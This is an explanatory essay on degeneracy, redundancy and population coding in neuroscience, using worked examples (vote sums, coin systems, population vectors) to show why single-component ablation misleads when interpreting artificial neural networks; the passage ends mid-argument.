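# Degeneracy and population coding in neuroscience as precedents for explaining artificial networks whose outputs have many weak causes

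## What does it mean for many weak components to produce an output together?

Many brain functions depend on large numbers of nerve cells, or neurons, but no single neuron is necessary. Neuroscientists describe parts of this as degeneracy and population coding. Degeneracy means that structurally different elements can do the same job. *The Brain's Best Kept Secret Is Its Degenerate Structure* (Albantakis, Bernard and colleagues, 2024) defines it as "multiple sets of solutions that can produce very similar system performance". Population coding means that many neurons jointly represent one value. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition, often work similarly, adding up many small contributions to produce an output. Diffuse causation is a convenient name for this shared pattern, in which many components produce an output together and removing any one of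 them changes little or nothing.

When many components each contribute weakly to an output, it is hard to learn what one of them does by removing it and seeing what goes wrong. Little goes wrong, so the investigator may conclude that the component does nothing. Neuroscientists have long worked with this difficulty, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of artificial networks, now face it too.

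### Weighted sums in brains and language models

A biological neuron receives signals from other neurons through contacts called synapses. Some signals raise the voltage across its membrane and others lower it, and strong synapses change it more than weak ones. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, which travels to other neurons. The exact timing of spikes varies between repetitions of an experiment, so neuroscientists often summarise a neuron's activity by its firing rate, which is the number of spikes in a time window divided by the window's length. Twelve spikes in half a second is a rate of 24 spikes per second, or 24 hertz.

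A unit in an artificial network is a drastic simplification of a biological neuron. It multiplies each input by a number (a weight), adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is a number called the unit's activation, which corresponds loosely to a firing rate. This leaves out the neuron's spikes and most of its timing but keeps the weighing and summing of inputs. Those are enough to produce diffuse causation, because a cell or unit that adds up a thousand inputs of similar size will seldom depend on any one of them.

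The summing is unusually explicit in the transformer, the design behind most large language models. The model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding. In the layers that follow, attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, and layers of neurons, known as MLP layers, transform the information at each position. Each component adds its result to a running total rather than overwriting what came before. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and the output of every earlier layer. After the last layer, a final operation, the unembedding, converts the total into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. An operation like this, which turns the activity of many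 components into one output, is called a readout.

Since the unembedding only multiplies and adds, the score of a token *t* splits into separate terms:

score(*t*) = *u*ₜ · *e* + *u*ₜ · *c*₁ + *u*ₜ · *c*₂ + …

Here *e* is the embedding, each *c* is what one head or neuron added, and *u*ₜ is the list of the unembedding's weights for token *t*. Each term raises or lowers that token's score. The model rescales the running total before the readout, so the split is exact only for a fixed scale. More seriously, the contributions are not independent, because later components take the running total as input. Removing an early head therefore also changes what later heads and neurons add.

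### Causes and the single-removal test

Which of these contributions caused an output depends on what counts as a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys theories in which a cause is something that can be manipulated to change its effect. In the interventionist version, X is a cause of Y if some manipulation of X would change Y. The manipulation must be "surgical", meaning that it affects Y only through X. Falling air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings a storm, but pushing the needle by hand brings no storm, so the needle's position is not a cause of the weather. If a patient can improve just from expecting a pill to work, giving the pill is not a surgical manipulation of the drug in it, because it can also affect the patient through that expectation.

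A researcher can easily set one activation in an artificial network to any value without directly changing anything else, but such precise manipulation is hard in a brain because drugs spread and knives cut passing fibres.

The simplest way to apply the interventionist idea is the single-removal test, in which the researcher removes one component and checks whether the output changes. If it does, the researcher concludes that the component matters, and otherwise rules it out. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, call this "single-element perturbation analysis" and observe that it has been the main framework both for historical cases of brain damage and for the newest techniques that use light or designer drugs. A positive result is good evidence if the removal was surgical, but negative results are less reliable.

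### Eleven votes

Suppose eleven components each add +1 or −1 to a sum, and the output is "yes" whenever the sum is above zero. Eight components add +1 and three add −1, so the sum is 5 and the output is "yes". A researcher then changes some of the eight +1 contributions, either setting them to zero or reversing their sign.

| Supporters changed | Sum after zeroing | Sum after reversing |
|---|---|---|
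| 0 | 5 (yes) | 5 (yes) |
| 1 | 4 (yes) | 3 (yes) |
| 2 | 3 (yes) | 1 (yes) |
| 3 | 2 (yes) | −1 (no) |
| 4 | 1 (yes) | −3 (no) |
| 5 | 0 (no) | −5 (no) |

Zeroing any one supporter, or any four, leaves the output at "yes". No component therefore passes the single-removal test, although the eight supporters together are plainly responsible, because zeroing them all brings the sum to −3. Zeroing one of the three opponents also leaves the output at "yes", and so would removing a twelfth component that always added nothing. The test therefore can't distinguish a supporter from an opponent or from a component that contributes nothing.

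The table also shows that the answer depends on how the researcher removes a component. A researcher who zeroes supporters must remove five, while one who reverses them must remove only three. The question of how many of the eight are needed is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the method of removal.

The example adapts one from *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018), in which a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made the difference, and Chockler and Halpern remark that in ordinary language the cause of such a win is somewhat "diffuse". They count a voter as a cause if the result would have depended on that vote under some other arrangement of the remaining votes. The voter's responsibility is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other votes that must change to make that vote decisive. In the 11–0 election N is 5, so each voter's responsibility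 is 1/6. In the 8–3 case two other supporters have to switch before a third becomes decisive, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1/3 and each opponent has none. This measure therefore distinguishes supporters from opponents, which removing one vote at a time did not. But it also depends on how votes are allowed to change. If they can only be set to zero, four other supporters' votes must change first, and each supporter's responsibility drops to 1/5.

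An output is overdetermined when more causes are present than it needs, so that it would have occurred without any one of them. Philosophers often use the word more narrowly, for cases in which each cause would have been enough alone, such as two rocks hitting a bottle at the same moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes these cases as "relatively rare" and as involving only a handful of causes. It also reports that David Lewis, whose 1973 theory defined causation by what would have happened without the cause, thought them unsuitable for testing a theory.

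### The same failure in working networks

Cases where several causes would each produce the same effect are marginal in everyday examples such as breaking a bottle, but they may be normal in neural networks. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that a layer with *n* neurons supplies *n* simultaneous causes to whatever comes next, and that some of them are likely to have similar effects. Methods that remove one component at a time would then systematically miss causes, because the remaining components could still produce the effect.

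Mueller considers the obvious reply that zeroing one supporter in the vote does change the sum, from 5 to 4, so a researcher who recorded the sum instead of the verdict would detect every supporter. Mueller grants that contributions in neural networks are often additive in this way, and that in 2024 nobody had yet shown a large language model in which simultaneous causes truly masked each other. This reply leaves two problems. Some units saturate, so either of two inputs drives them almost to their maximum, and losing one input barely changes their output. Researchers also usually keep only the components whose effect exceeds some cut-off, which turns a graded measurement back into a yes-or-no verdict.

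*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports a real counterpart of the vote in models that take in both images and text, when the picture conflicts with what the model learned in training. In one model, Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 attention heads together flipped a set of answers, and for 85.5% of those answers, removing any single head was not enough. Removing single heads still lowered the margin in favour of the original answer by between 0.2 and 1.7 points. So these heads behave like the eight supporters, each of whom contributes to the result but can't decide it alone. In a second model, PaliGemma 3B, only 35.3% of the flipped answers needed more than one head removed, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. How widely causation is spread evidently varies between models, so it has to be measured.

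Measuring the margin does not fix the test in every case. Sometimes one component keeps another inactive, and the second takes over only when the first is gone. Philosophers call this preemption. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves that single removals can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. It constructs one of each, with the same activation, the same local influence on the output and no effect when removed alone. The two differ only once the researcher has removed the components that the backup stands in for. Geneticists have long studied redundant genes in a similar way, by switching off the suspected backup and varying the main gene, then doing the reverse.

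If removing one component barely changes the output, the component could be either redundant or irrelevant. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that removing a single unit shifted a language model's predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat, a unit of information, and interprets this as "redundancy, not irrelevance". That may well be right, but the evidence for it has to come from removing what the units have in common from all of them at once.

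Fakhar and Hilgetag give an example where the test gets the ranking wrong. They evolved a very small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders and removed its neurons one at a time. Removing neuron 0 did almost no damage. But when they removed neurons in many different combinations and averaged the damage from removing each one, neuron 0 ranked as the most important. Cutting only the connection from neuron 0 back to itself also did more damage than cutting any other connection, even though deleting the whole neuron removes that connection too. The network played poorly (it scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a human), so it provides little evidence about how often such misrankings occur in large networks, but it shows that they can occur with only a dozen or so units.

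### Lesion, silencing and ablation

Researchers have three main ways to remove a component. In brains, a lesion permanently destroys neurons, while silencing suppresses them temporarily. The equivalent in artificial networks is ablation, which removes or overwrites a component's activity while the model runs.

Lesions are the oldest of the three. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) traces surgical removal of brain tissue back to Jean Pierre Flourens in the 1820s. Surgeons still use suction for this, which also destroys nerve fibres passing through the area. Injected toxins can kill the cell bodies and spare those fibres. To silence cells, experimenters inject a drug such as muscimol, which takes 10 to 20 minutes to work fully and wears off after some hours, or cool the surface of the brain with an implanted loop. In newer methods, they use a virus to make chosen cells produce a light-sensitive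 protein, then control those cells with light within milliseconds.

The choice of method can change the result, as it does in the vote. Bell and Bultitude cite work on the frontal eye fields, an area involved in directing gaze. Patients with permanent damage there were worse at suppressing eye movements, whereas temporarily disrupting the same area with magnetic pulses made people better at it. Such conflicts arise partly because a damaged brain reorganises. Doctors and researchers often see a patient weeks or years after a stroke, when the remaining tissue may have partly compensated for the loss.

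An artificial network with fixed weights does not recover in this way, but the method of ablation matters just as much. Researchers can set an activation to zero, replace it with its average over many inputs (mean ablation), or replace it with its value on another input (resampling). *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) compared these methods on a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect, so the selected neurons passed the usual test. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with values from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed, because the activations were almost constant from one question to the next. The model needed that steady signal, but there was no sign that it carried information about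 the particular city. In terms of the vote, these neurons add +1 whatever the question, so zeroing them lowers the total but replacing them with their average does not.

Silencing a neuron resembles zeroing a component of an artificial network, since the neuron's firing rate falls to or near zero. Neuroscientists have no easy way to hold a cell at its typical rate instead, so silencing an area may remove information, or only constant background activity that other areas rely on.

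Neuroscientists encountered these problems first, partly because they started much earlier and partly because they had little choice. For most of two centuries, causal evidence about the brain came mainly from damage, and a surgeon can try only a few lesions in any one animal. Yavuz, by contrast, could test all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons. But the number of subsets grows quickly. The 21 heads in Qwen-VL already have about two million, and a whole model has far more than anyone could ever test.

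In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that neuroscience and interpretability have gone through the same stages. Neuroscientists first hoped that single cells that respond to faces would explain how the brain recognises them, and later turned to what many cells convey jointly. The population vector, for example, adds up the preferred directions of many neurons, weighted by their activity. Interpretability researchers began with single units that seemed to detect recognisable objects, then found that a unit's apparent selectivity was a poor guide to how much the network's performance depended on that unit.

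## How does degeneracy differ from redundancy, and can it be measured?

If losing one component changes nothing, the system may contain spare copies of it (redundancy) or different components that can do the same job under the current conditions (degeneracy). Copies fail under the same conditions, while different components may not.

The biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued for this distinction in *Degeneracy and Complexity in Biological Systems* (2001). They define redundant elements as identical, so they do the same thing in every context. Degenerate elements differ in structure and may do the same thing in one context but different things in another.

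The best-known example is the genetic code. Cells build proteins from 20 kinds of amino acid, reading their instructions three chemical letters at a time. The four letters make 64 possible triplets, called codons, so most amino acids have several. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* gives the example of serine, which has the codons UCU, UCC, UCA and UCG, so a mutation in the last letter makes no difference. But the same mutation elsewhere can affect codons with the same output differently. If the middle letter changes from C to A, UCU becomes UAU, the codon for a different amino acid, while UCA becomes UAA, which ends the protein early.

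Edelman and Gally also drew on experiments that disable, or knock out, a single gene in mice. In up to 30% of cases, the knockout has little or no visible effect. They also describe two fruit-fly proteins for which experimenters can delete either gene but not both.

The flies are better evidence than the mice. If knocking out a gene has no visible effect, the gene may have a backup, be irrelevant, or do something nobody tested for. Deleting both fly genes rules out irrelevance, because it shows that each gene matters once the other is missing. But this shows only that the two proteins share a function. To call them degenerate, a biologist must also know that they differ, and preferably find a condition in which the difference matters.

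Many biologists called this pattern "functional redundancy". Edelman and Gally rejected the name because it suggests that evolution kept the extra elements as excess capacity or insurance. An engineer may install a second, identical pump in case the first breaks. Natural selection can't plan for a breakdown and can only favour some existing variants over others. Edelman and Gally therefore considered degeneracy both a precondition of natural selection and an unavoidable product of it.

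Other researchers have only partly adopted their terminology. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* lists "distributed redundancy", "distributed robustness", "extrinsic buffering" and even "functional redundancy" as other names for degeneracy. Paclet and Duprat (2026) point out in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* that mathematicians use the word in almost the opposite sense. In mathematics, parameters are degenerate when they compute exactly the same function for every input.

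### Measuring overlap in bits

Edelman and Gally's definition does not specify how different two structures have to be. No two neurons are exactly alike, so on a strict reading almost everything in the brain would be degenerate. Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman had already proposed a way around this problem in *Measures of Degeneracy and Redundancy in Biological Networks* (1999). They used information theory to compare elements by their effects on a chosen output rather than by their structures.

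Their measures build on mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty about a variable is its entropy, *H*. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and two separate tosses have 2 bits. For a group of elements *X* and an output *O*, the mutual information is

MI(*X*; *O*) = *H*(*X*) + *H*(*O*) − *H*(*X*, *O*)

where the last term is the uncertainty about both together. If *X* and *O* always show the same coin toss, all three terms are 1 bit, and the mutual information is also 1 bit. If they show separate tosses, the last term is 2 bits and the mutual information is zero.

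Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot distinguish a cause from an effect. This is a particular problem in a body, where influence runs in a loop. Neurons in the spinal cord drive muscles, and sensors in those muscles send signals back to the same neurons.

To make the measure causal, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman add random fluctuations of a fixed size to one subset of elements, independently for each element, and none to the others. They then compute the mutual information between that subset and the output in the disturbed system. Only the subset receives noise, so any resulting variation in the output must come from it. This is an intervention in the sense of the previous section, but it applies many random disturbances to the elements instead of removing them. They write the causal version as MIᴾ, where P stands for perturbation.

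Redundancy is then the sum of the single elements' contributions minus the contribution of the whole system:

*R* = Σᵢ MIᴾ(*X*ᵢ; *O*) − MIᴾ(*X*; *O*)

If every element contributes separate information, the individual contributions add up to the total and *R* is zero. If several elements carry the same information, the sum counts it several times and *R* is positive.

Degeneracy involves subsets of every size *k*, from single elements up to the whole system of *n*:

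*D* = Σₖ [ ⟨MIᴾ(*X*ᵏ; *O*)⟩ − (*k*/*n*) · MIᴾ(*X*; *O*) ]

The angle brackets stand for the average over all subsets of size *k*. The term after the minus sign is a subset's proportional share of the total information, which is three tenths for three elements in a system of ten. *D* adds up how far the average for each subset size exceeds that share.

The formula is easier to interpret after some rearranging. Every subset has a counterpart that contains all the remaining elements. Pairing them off shows that *D* is half the sum, over *k* from 1 to *n* − 1, of the average value of

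MIᴾ(subset; *O*) + MIᴾ(remainder; *O*) − MIᴾ(*X*; *O*)

*D* depends on how much information about the output both parts contain when the system is split in two. This makes it relevant to lesions, because information contained in both parts survives the loss of either one.

### Three systems of coins

Three small systems show how these measures behave. For simplicity, the calculations use plain mutual information, without injected noise.

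In the first system, the three elements are copies of one coin toss, which is also the output. One element carries 1 bit about the output, and so do two or three together. *R* is therefore 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 bits. A single element exceeds its proportional share by 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 of a bit, and a pair exceeds its share by 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 of a bit, so *D* is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 bit.

Now suppose that each element shows its own coin and the output consists of all three results. One element carries 1 bit, two carry 2 and three carry 3. The elements' information doesn't overlap, so *R* is zero, and every subset carries its proportional share, so *D* is also zero.

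Finally, suppose there are three independent coins, *a*, *b* and *c*, and each element holds the results of a different pair: *a* and *b*, *b* and *c*, or *a* and *c*. The output again consists of all three results. One element carries 2 bits, and any two elements together carry all 3. *R* is 2 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 3 bits, and *D* is (2 − 1) + (3 − 2) = 2 bits.

| System | Bits in one element | Bits in two | Bits in all three | *R* | *D* | *D* ÷ total |
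|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent coins | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlapping pairs | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |

Removing one element does not distinguish the copies from the overlapping pairs, because in both systems the two remaining elements still carry all the information. Removing two elements does, because the last copy still carries all the information but the last overlapping element carries only two of the three coins. *Measuring the Redundancy of Information from a Source Failure Perspective* (Milzman, 2024) bases a measure on losses of this kind. It takes the engineering idea of redundancy, the amount of duplication a system needs to tolerate faults, and applies it to information from several sources.

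*D* correctly gives the highest score to the overlapping pairs, where each element shares something with the others but lacks a coin that they have. But the copies don't score zero, although they are the textbook case of redundancy. Dividing by the total information (1 bit for the copies and 3 bits for each of the other systems) even makes the copies score higher than the overlapping pairs. Exact copies have the highest possible *D* for a given total, because no subset can carry more information than the whole system, which limits *D* to (*n* − 1)/2 times the total, the value that copies reach. When two networks carry different amounts of information, the choice of whether to divide by the total may therefore determine which one counts as more degenerate.

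This is compatible with the original paper, whose claim is weaker than later summaries suggest. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman reported that degeneracy was low in simulated networks whose elements affected the output independently. It was also low in redundant networks, where many elements affected the output in a similar way and had no independent effects. Their redundant example was a network with connections between all its units. The coin copies' score also counts as low, since it is half that of the overlapping pairs before division. A network whose units all do the same thing carries little information in total, which limits how high *D* can go.

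Paclet and Duprat go further and write that in a fully redundant system the two terms of the formula cancel entirely. They use an equivalent version of it:

*D* = Σₖ [ (*k*/*n*) · *R*(whole) − ⟨*R*(subset of size *k*)⟩ ]

For the three copies, the redundancy of the whole is 2 bits, so the proportional amounts for one, two and three elements are 2/3, 4/3 and 2. The actual redundancies are 0, 1 and 2, starting at 0 because a single element has nothing to duplicate. The differences are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which again add up to 1 bit, so the terms do not cancel. A system can therefore have a *D* above zero without being degenerate in Edelman and Gally's sense.

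This result does not depend on leaving out the noise. Injecting separate noise into three copies would make them differ, so the closest equivalent is three elements that push equally on a single output, which also has background noise. Suppose all the noise is Gaussian and the noise injected into each element has three times the variance of the background. Disturbing one element then gives 1 bit, disturbing two gives 1.40 and disturbing all three gives 1.66. *R* is about 1.34 bits and *D* about 0.74. *D* is positive whenever each additional element adds less information than the one before, whether or not the elements are alike.

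Tononi, Sporns and Edelman also found that degeneracy rose with complexity, a measure they had developed earlier. *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* describes complexity as low when the elements of a system are independent, low when they are all synchronised, and highest in between. The review *Degeneracy* also links the two conceptually, since complex systems are both integrated and segregated, and degenerate components are both functionally redundant and functionally independent. But part of the correlation may come from the mathematics, because the formula for complexity is the same sum as Paclet and Duprat's version of *D*, with a measure of how strongly the elements depend on one another in place of *R*. The complexity formula also gives 1 bit for three copies of a coin.

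### Synergy, and the number of subsets

Another difficulty is that some information exists only in combinations of elements. Suppose two elements are each a fair coin flip, and the output is whether they match. Neither element alone provides any information about the output, but together they determine it. This is called synergy, and it makes *R* negative (0 + 0 − 1 = −1).

Paclet and Duprat point out that *R* is therefore redundancy minus synergy, so a value of zero may mean that the two have cancelled out. For example, if both elements also receive a copy of a third coin, and that coin is added to the output, each element carries 1 bit about the output and the two together carry 2, so *R* is zero. *D* is also zero. The elements duplicate the third coin completely, and neither can reveal the match alone, but two independent coins would produce the same figures. *R* = 0 therefore does not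 show that nothing overlaps.

A newer approach, partial information decomposition, separates the information that several sources share from the information that only one of them has and from the synergy between them. According to *Shannon invariants* (2025), researchers have already used it to study how artificial networks spread information across units and layers. The method is hard to use with many sources because the number of terms grows from 4 for two sources to 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five. Paclet and Duprat add that the calculation becomes manageable if all the variables follow bell curves, but the shared information is then the smaller of the individual contributions, however strongly the sources are correlated. They argue that those correlations are needed to tell redundancy from degeneracy, so the simplified method would not measure the difference.

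The 1999 measures need fewer terms, but they still involve subsets of every size, and a system with 50 elements has more than a quadrillion subsets. *Algorithmic Perspectives of Network Transitive Reduction Problems and their Applications to Synthesis* says that biologists have made little use of such measures partly because there are no efficient procedures for large networks. Researchers can estimate the averages from a sample of subsets, or they can group the parameters into a few blocks, one for each pathway, as Paclet and Duprat suggest for a model with about 50 parameters.

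Paclet and Duprat acknowledge that the result depends on how the blocks are grouped. If a researcher treats two of the three copies as one block, *R* drops from 2 bits to 1 and *D* drops from 1 bit to half a bit, although the system is the same. The result also depends on the strength of the noise. The version for nonlinear models also adds a little noise to the other blocks, and weakening that noise increases the information attributed to the block under study. A value of *D* is therefore hard to interpret without the list of blocks and the noise settings.

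A high degeneracy score also does not necessarily mean that a network is in good condition. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* applies the 1999 measure to networks of ten nodes that switch on and off according to random rules, and reports that average degeneracy rose as the experimenters cut the connections of more nodes. Damage can therefore increase the score, which is a problem for using it as an index of robustness.

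### Four inputs to one neuron

Even with a reliable formula, a researcher would have to decide what to count as an element and what to count as the output. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate the difference between redundancy and degeneracy with a neuron that receives signals from four others. In one version, each input can make the neuron fire by itself, and they call the inputs redundant. In the other, the inputs have different strengths and none can make the neuron fire alone. Only certain combinations can, and they call those combinations degenerate.

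Suppose the neuron fires when its inputs add up to at least 10. Four inputs of 12 would each be enough alone. If the inputs are 7, 5, 4 and 3, no single one is enough, but the 7 is enough with any other input, and so are the 5, 4 and 3 together. In both cases, when all four inputs are active, the neuron still fires if any one is removed. If the threshold then rises to 12, the 7 and 5 are still enough together, but the 7 and 4 are not. A change in threshold affects the four equal inputs identically, because at any threshold either each is enough alone or none is.

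Paclet and Duprat object that the four input neurons are the same in both versions and only the strength of their synapses has changed. Albantakis and colleagues therefore treat synaptic strength as part of the structure, without discussing that choice. If the structure included only the cell bodies, the second version would be redundant as well. Whether a system counts as redundant thus depends on how finely the researcher divides it and which details count as part of each element.

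Another problem with the example is that it changes two things at once. The inputs go from sufficient to insufficient, and from equal to unequal. Four equal inputs of 5 would fall in between, since no input could fire the neuron alone but any two could. The eight supporters in the eleven-vote example are similar, because the result needs several of them but any supporter could replace any other. Under Edelman and Gally's definition, such inputs are redundant. So a system that needs a combination is degenerate only if the members of that combination also differ in a way that could matter.

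Whether two versions of a circuit do the same thing can also depend on which output is chosen. Paclet and Duprat mention two settings of a spinal circuit that bend a joint by 43° and 47°. The settings do the same thing if the output is the rough size of the movement, but not if it is the exact timing of the motor neurons' activity. Paclet also helped build a simulated elbow in which 12 spinal neurons control two opposing muscles. Sensors in the muscles (spindles) detect length and speed, and sensors in the tendons detect tension. Without the spindle signals, the model produced no valid movements. Without the tendon signals, it still moved smoothly, though more slowly and over a smaller range, but it never produced the three-part sequence of muscle bursts that accompanies fast movements. The model therefore needs the tendon signals if the output is that sequence, but not if the output is a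 smooth movement.

Researchers have made the same mistake with real brains. Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres connecting the brain's two halves, and for years the operation seemed to have no effect on behaviour. In the early 1960s, researchers found clear deficits when they tested the two halves separately.

### Divergence in new conditions

Paclet and Duprat require evidence from several sets of conditions, because a single set cannot separate degeneracy from redundancy. After finding many different arrangements that produce the same behaviour, the researcher must test them under conditions they were not selected for and show that they diverge. Redundant arrangements will all fail together, while some degenerate ones will hold up better than others.

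This criterion avoids some of the problems with *D*. Exact copies have a positive *D*, but they respond identically to any change that affects them all equally, so they can't pass a test of divergence. The test also doesn't require enumerating subsets. But its result applies only to particular conditions and can vary between them, so it doesn't provide a general score. For example, two circuits in a crab's nervous system that produce similar rhythms diverge under a hormone but not under a signal from a sensory neuron. Paclet and Duprat conclude that degeneracy is a relation between a system, an output and a perturbation. They compare it to solubility, which is a real property of a substance but always depends on the solvent.

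Whether two components are interchangeable also depends on how long the perturbation lasts. Two motor units, each a motor neuron and the muscle fibres it controls, may be interchangeable during a movement of a few hundred milliseconds. But several weeks of training or immobility can change their fibres, and the two units may then respond differently.

Paclet and Duprat also want to use *D* to measure how much the body adds to the nervous system's degeneracy. They propose calculating it twice for the same circuit, first with muscle activation as the output and then with the resulting movement, and subtracting the first value from the second. Because many patterns of activation lead to the same movement, they predict a positive difference and would regard a negative one as an error. But the formula allows a negative difference. In the system of overlapping pairs, suppose a later step discards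 coins *b* and *c*, so that the final output is coin *a* alone. The total information falls from 3 bits to 1, and *D* falls from 2 bits to 2/3 of a bit. Ignoring differences between outputs makes more arrangements equivalent, but it also removes information that contributes to *D*, so a negative difference could be a genuine finding.

They have not yet applied their proposal to data. In a test of divergence, one clear divergence shows that two arrangements differ in a way that matters for the output. But if the arrangements keep responding alike, the researcher can call them redundant only for the perturbations tried so far.

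## How does a population of neurons settle on one output?

When a monkey reaches for a button, its arm moves in one direction, but many neurons in its motor cortex (a region that helps control movement) change their firing. Most of them would also have changed their firing for a reach in another direction. Some readout has to turn this activity into a single movement. Neuroscientists have proposed several rules for how it does so, and have tested them by silencing or stimulating some of the neurons and measuring the resulting errors.

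### Broad tuning and the population vector

A neuron's tuning curve shows its average firing rate for each value of some quantity, such as the direction of a reach. The direction with the highest rate is the neuron's preferred direction. Tuning is broad when the rate falls off gradually on either side, so the neuron responds to a wide range of directions.

In motor cortex, a cosine describes this fall-off well:

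*d*(M) = *b* + *k* cos θ

Here *d*(M) is the firing rate during a movement in direction M, and θ is the angle between that movement and the cell's preferred direction. The constant *b* is the cell's average rate, and *k* is how far the rate rises and falls around it. For one typical cell, *b* and *k* were both about 17 spikes per second. The cell fired at about 35 spikes per second for reaches in its preferred direction, at 17 for reaches at right angles to it, and hardly at all for reaches in the opposite direction.

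A single cell of this kind is a poor guide to the direction of a reach. A rate of 26 spikes per second fits any reach at 60° to the cell's preferred direction, and in three-dimensional space those reaches form a cone. The rate also varies when the monkey repeats the same reach.

Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets*, proposed a way of combining such cells. Each cell "votes" for its preferred direction, and the strength of the vote is the change in its firing rate. A cell that fires below its average rate votes for the opposite direction. Adding up the votes gives the population vector:

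*P*(M) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(M) *C*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ(M) = *d*ᵢ(M) − *b*ᵢ

*C*ᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in the preferred direction of cell *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of its vote.

They applied the formula to 475 cells from two rhesus monkeys as the monkeys reached from a central point at shoulder height to targets in eight directions. The population vector missed the direction of the reach by 14.6° on average. When they recalculated it every 20 milliseconds, it could point in the direction of the reach well before the arm moved, in one example 160 milliseconds before.

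Georgopoulos and his co-authors tested how many cells the code needs by drawing random samples of 10 to 475 cells and measuring how much the population vector's direction varied from sample to sample. The variation fell steeply at first and levelled off at about 150 cells. With all 475 cells, 95% of the vectors lay within about 11° of their average direction. They concluded that the population vector is "relatively immune to cell loss".

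The average error of 14.6° is larger than this spread of 11°, so part of the error must be systematic, and more cells of the same kind would not remove that part. One likely reason is that the preferred directions did not cover space quite evenly. If each cell's noise is independent, the spread shrinks with the square root of the number of cells, so the curve levels off without ever reaching a floor. By that rule, a spread of 11° with 475 cells corresponds to about 20° with 150. The simulated noise was independent because the experimenters had not recorded the cells simultaneously and so could not measure any fluctuations that the cells shared.

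### Eight neurons in a plane

An example shows how losing a neuron changes the sum. Suppose eight neurons have preferred directions 45° apart in a plane, each with cosine tuning and *k* = 1, and the animal moves in the direction 0°. Each neuron's vote then has one component along the movement and one perpendicular to it, towards 90°.

| Preferred direction | Weight | Part along 0° | Part towards 90° |
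|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 135° | −0.71 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 180° | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 225° | −0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 270° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 315° | 0.71 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum | | 4 | 0 |

The population vector correctly points to 0° and has a length of 4. The neuron tuned to 180° contributes as much as the one tuned to 0°, because a drop in its firing adds to the vector in the opposite direction, 0°.

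If the neuron tuned to 0° is lost, the vector shrinks from 4 to 3 but still points at 0°. A researcher who looked only at the direction of the movement would conclude that this neuron, the most active of the eight, did nothing. If the neuron tuned to 45° is lost instead, the remaining contributions add up to 3.5 along the movement and −0.5 perpendicular to it, so the vector points about 8° off, on the side opposite to the lost neuron. Losing the neuron tuned to 315° as well cancels this error and brings the direction back to 0°, so removing two neurons can change the direction less than removing one.

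With ten neurons for each preferred direction, the full vector has a length of 40, and losing one neuron tuned to 45° shifts it by only 0.7°. Losing all ten again shifts it by 8°. This is a simple form of diffuse causation, and the effect of removing any one neuron shrinks as the population grows.

Georgopoulos and his co-authors also used the vector's length to predict how far the hand would travel in each 20-millisecond step, so a shorter vector would mean a slower reach. Losing the neuron tuned to 0° should therefore slow the movement without changing its direction.

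As with the eleven votes, the result depends on how the neuron is removed. The calculation so far deleted the lost neuron's vote, which is equivalent to holding the neuron at its average rate. If silencing takes its rate to zero instead, and the readout still treats the average rate as neutral, the neuron votes in the opposite direction. With *b* = 1, silencing the neuron tuned to 45° would then shift the vector by 23° instead of 8°, or by 1.8° instead of 0.7° in the larger population.

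### A formula chosen by the experimenter

A researcher can calculate a population vector from recordings whether or not anything in the brain calculates one. The 1988 results don't show whether it does, because the formula would have worked for almost any population with the right kind of tuning.

Georgopoulos and colleagues proved in an appendix that the weighted average of the cells' preferred directions points along the movement if each cell's tuning is symmetric around its preferred direction, the preferred directions are spread evenly, and strongly and weakly tuned cells are mixed evenly across directions. The proof starts with a single cell. If we multiply every possible movement direction by the cell's weight for that movement and average the results, the average points in the cell's preferred direction because the contributions on either side balance. The weight depends only on the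 angle between the movement and the preferred direction, so the two can swap roles. If we hold the movement fixed and average the weighted preferred directions across cells, the result therefore points along the movement.

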